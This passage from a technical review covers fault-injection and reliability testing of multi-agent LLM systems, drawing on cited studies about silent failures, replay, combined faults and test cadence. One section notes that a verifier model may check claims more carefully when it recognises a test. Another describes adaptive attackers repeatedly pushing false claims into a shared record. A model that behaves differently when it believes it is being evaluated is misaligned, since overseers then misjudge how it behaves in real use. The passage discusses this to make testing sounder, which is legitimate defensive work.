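They also found no sign that a larger model handles faults better. They compared the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Under faults, the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score, and it completed 91.1% of runs against 95.6% for the smaller one. The 4.4-point difference in completion rate has a 95% interval from −0.2 to 9.3, so it may be due to chance. The experiment also can't rule out a modest benefit from size. Both models come from one family, so the result is weak evidence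 about the gap between a small model and the best current ones.

### Do injected errors look like real ones?

A missing bracket has the same effect on a parser whether a tester or a model left it out. The difference between injected and real faults matters more when a language model has to judge them, because an agent's own mistakes may fit their surroundings better than planted ones. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, classed 75% of naturally occurring failures as silent, meaning the team returned a plausible but unusable answer with no error signal. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, only 20.7% of failures after injected communication faults were silent. The two studies define silence differently and cover different tasks, but the gap suggests that injected faults can be easier to notice.

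Replaying recorded failures avoids artificial wording. Luan and colleagues built SymTrace, a tool that records every model reply and tool result during a run. To replay the run, it restarts the system and returns the recorded results as long as each new request matches the old one. The replay ends at a chosen step, and the run continues live.

Replay reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% when the researchers ran the task again. When at least nine recorded steps came before the chosen point, the advantage grew to 25.7 percentage points. Replay sometimes failed to reproduce the failure because everything after that point could still change. In one case, a request to Wikipedia succeeded in the original run but was rejected during the replay for exceeding a rate limit.

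If the system keeps a shared record, the tester can save the bad patch with the committed state at that moment, then submit the patch to the new version of the system. Only tests that involve a language model need several attempts. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that failures within one fixed system tend to be of only a few kinds and to recur. If so, even a modest collection of recorded failures could cover many of them.

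But a collection of recorded failures contains only those that someone noticed. If most failures are silent, obvious ones will be over-represented. Testers should therefore look for errors in successful runs too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 successful debates between agents and found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

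### Faults that cluster and combine

Most injection tests introduce one fault at a time, but real faults often occur together. Pitre and colleagues found that agents that had agreed on an answer too early were 2.8 times as likely as usual to ignore a tool's result later. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), reviewers labelled 500 failed runs and found repeated unsuccessful repairs in 119. In 78 of those, they also found two other kinds of problem.

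Clustering faults can change the outcome even when the contamination rate stays the same. Ten malformed updates spread over ten runs may cause one retry in each run. If all ten occur in a single run, that run may use up its retries and fail. The validator keeps all ten out of the record in both cases.

*ReliabilityBench*, published in January 2026, tested the combined effect of differently worded requests and failing tools on tasks such as booking meetings and flights. It reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 96.88% of runs at baseline and 84.0% with both stresses. Tool faults alone seem to have done little damage, because the model passed 96.25% of a separate set of runs with a mixture of them.

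The size of the combined effect is uncertain, however. Only 80 of the model's runs had neither stress, and the 96.88% baseline is not a possible score out of 80. It equals 155 out of 160, which suggests that it includes runs with tool faults. The study also covered only Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, with two runs per setting. Its suggestion that mixed faults partly cancel out is based on a difference of two runs out of 80 from rate limits alone.

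It makes sense to test each fault alone first, which shows which safeguard failed, and then to test combinations. Four fault types give six pairs, and the most useful are those in which one fault disables the safeguard against the other. For example, the tester can inject the false claim that the bridge opened in 1923 and also cut off the verifier's reply. If the system treats a missing verdict as approval, it records the claim, even though it might have passed both tests separately.

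### Random faults and deliberate attackers

Iannillo and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers from their fault mix, and random tests of any kind are a poor substitute for an attacker, who looks for the weakest point and keeps using it. If one of 200 malformed patches gets past the validator, the contamination rate is 0.5%, but an attacker who finds that patch can succeed every time.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a false claim is accepted. If each claim has an independent 43% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of *n* is accepted is 1 − 0.57^*n*, which is 94% for five attempts. An attacker who learns from each rejection may need fewer attempts.

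Attacks need their own test, in which people or models try to get a particular change into the record and can adapt after each failure. The results should include how many attempts the attackers had and what they knew about the system. Averaging these results with those from random faults would hide the weakness the attackers were looking for. Random faults remain the better test of ordinary mistakes, such as a misplaced bracket, because an agent making such a mistake isn't trying to exploit the system.

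### Could models or developers recognise the test?

A model that recognises a test may check claims more carefully than it normally would, which would make the measured acceptance rate too low. This can affect a verifier agent but not the validator's verdict on a given patch. The bridge record would look like a test, because real work rarely involves one source and one claim about an obscure bridge. The same false claim is harder to recognise as a test in a copy of a real record with hundreds of entries.

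Hiding the injection labels is necessary but may not be enough. The tester can also show another model a mixture of injected and natural errors and ask which are which. If it does much better than guessing, the injected errors differ detectably from the natural ones. A score near chance is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the verifier couldn't tell them apart.

Developers can also tune a system to its tests. If they adjust the prompt until the verifier rejects 200 known false claims, its score on those claims no longer predicts how it will handle new ones. The remedy is to test it on faults that the developers never see. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), which studies whether agents' commands reach the computer unchanged, took a similar precaution. It applied its rules to held-back sessions from two outside developers, with 1,921 commands on Windows and 161,214 on Linux.

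The held-back set should include kinds of fault that are missing from the known tests. If developers have fixed how their system handles truncated patches, it will probably pass another hundred tests of that kind, but they may never have considered duplicate keys. Once the developers have studied a held-back failure, it should move to the known tests, and someone has to write a replacement.

### When do the tests need repeating?

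The tests need repeating after every change that could affect their result, and how much to repeat depends on what changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Schema, write contract, parser or repair code | All malformed and unauthorised updates, once each |
| Model or prompt | False claims and loops, several times each, plus a new count of natural faults |
| No known change, but the provider can update the model | A small set of false claims and loops at regular intervals |

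Tests for changes to the validator take little compute because they don't need a language model, so they can run automatically before each release. A schema change may also require new false-claim tests. For example, if every claim must now include a quotation, the verifier has more information for checking claims.

PatchBoard needs more frequent checks because its Architect agent writes a new schema and new write contracts for each task. A validator that passed its tests on one task may enforce a carelessly written contract on the next. Before the other agents start, a program could check each new blueprint against a fixed list of writes that must never succeed, such as an extractor approving its own claim.

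Tests that involve a language model need to be repeated. Luan and colleagues reran each task from 54 successful runs three times, with the same settings and a temperature of 0. In 39 of the 54 cases, at least one rerun failed. A single failure after a prompt change is therefore weak evidence that the change did harm.

A new model can also make some natural faults more common and others less common. Nanda and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 at Meta. The agent failed to follow instructions in 18.7% of sessions with Sonnet and 13.2% with Opus, but it looped in 2.2% of sessions with Sonnet and 3.6% with Opus. If a detector stopped 96% of loops with either model, about 0.9 sessions in 1,000 would have an unstopped loop with Sonnet and 1.4 with Opus. The halt rate would be the same for both models, so testers would have to count natural loops again to detect the increase.
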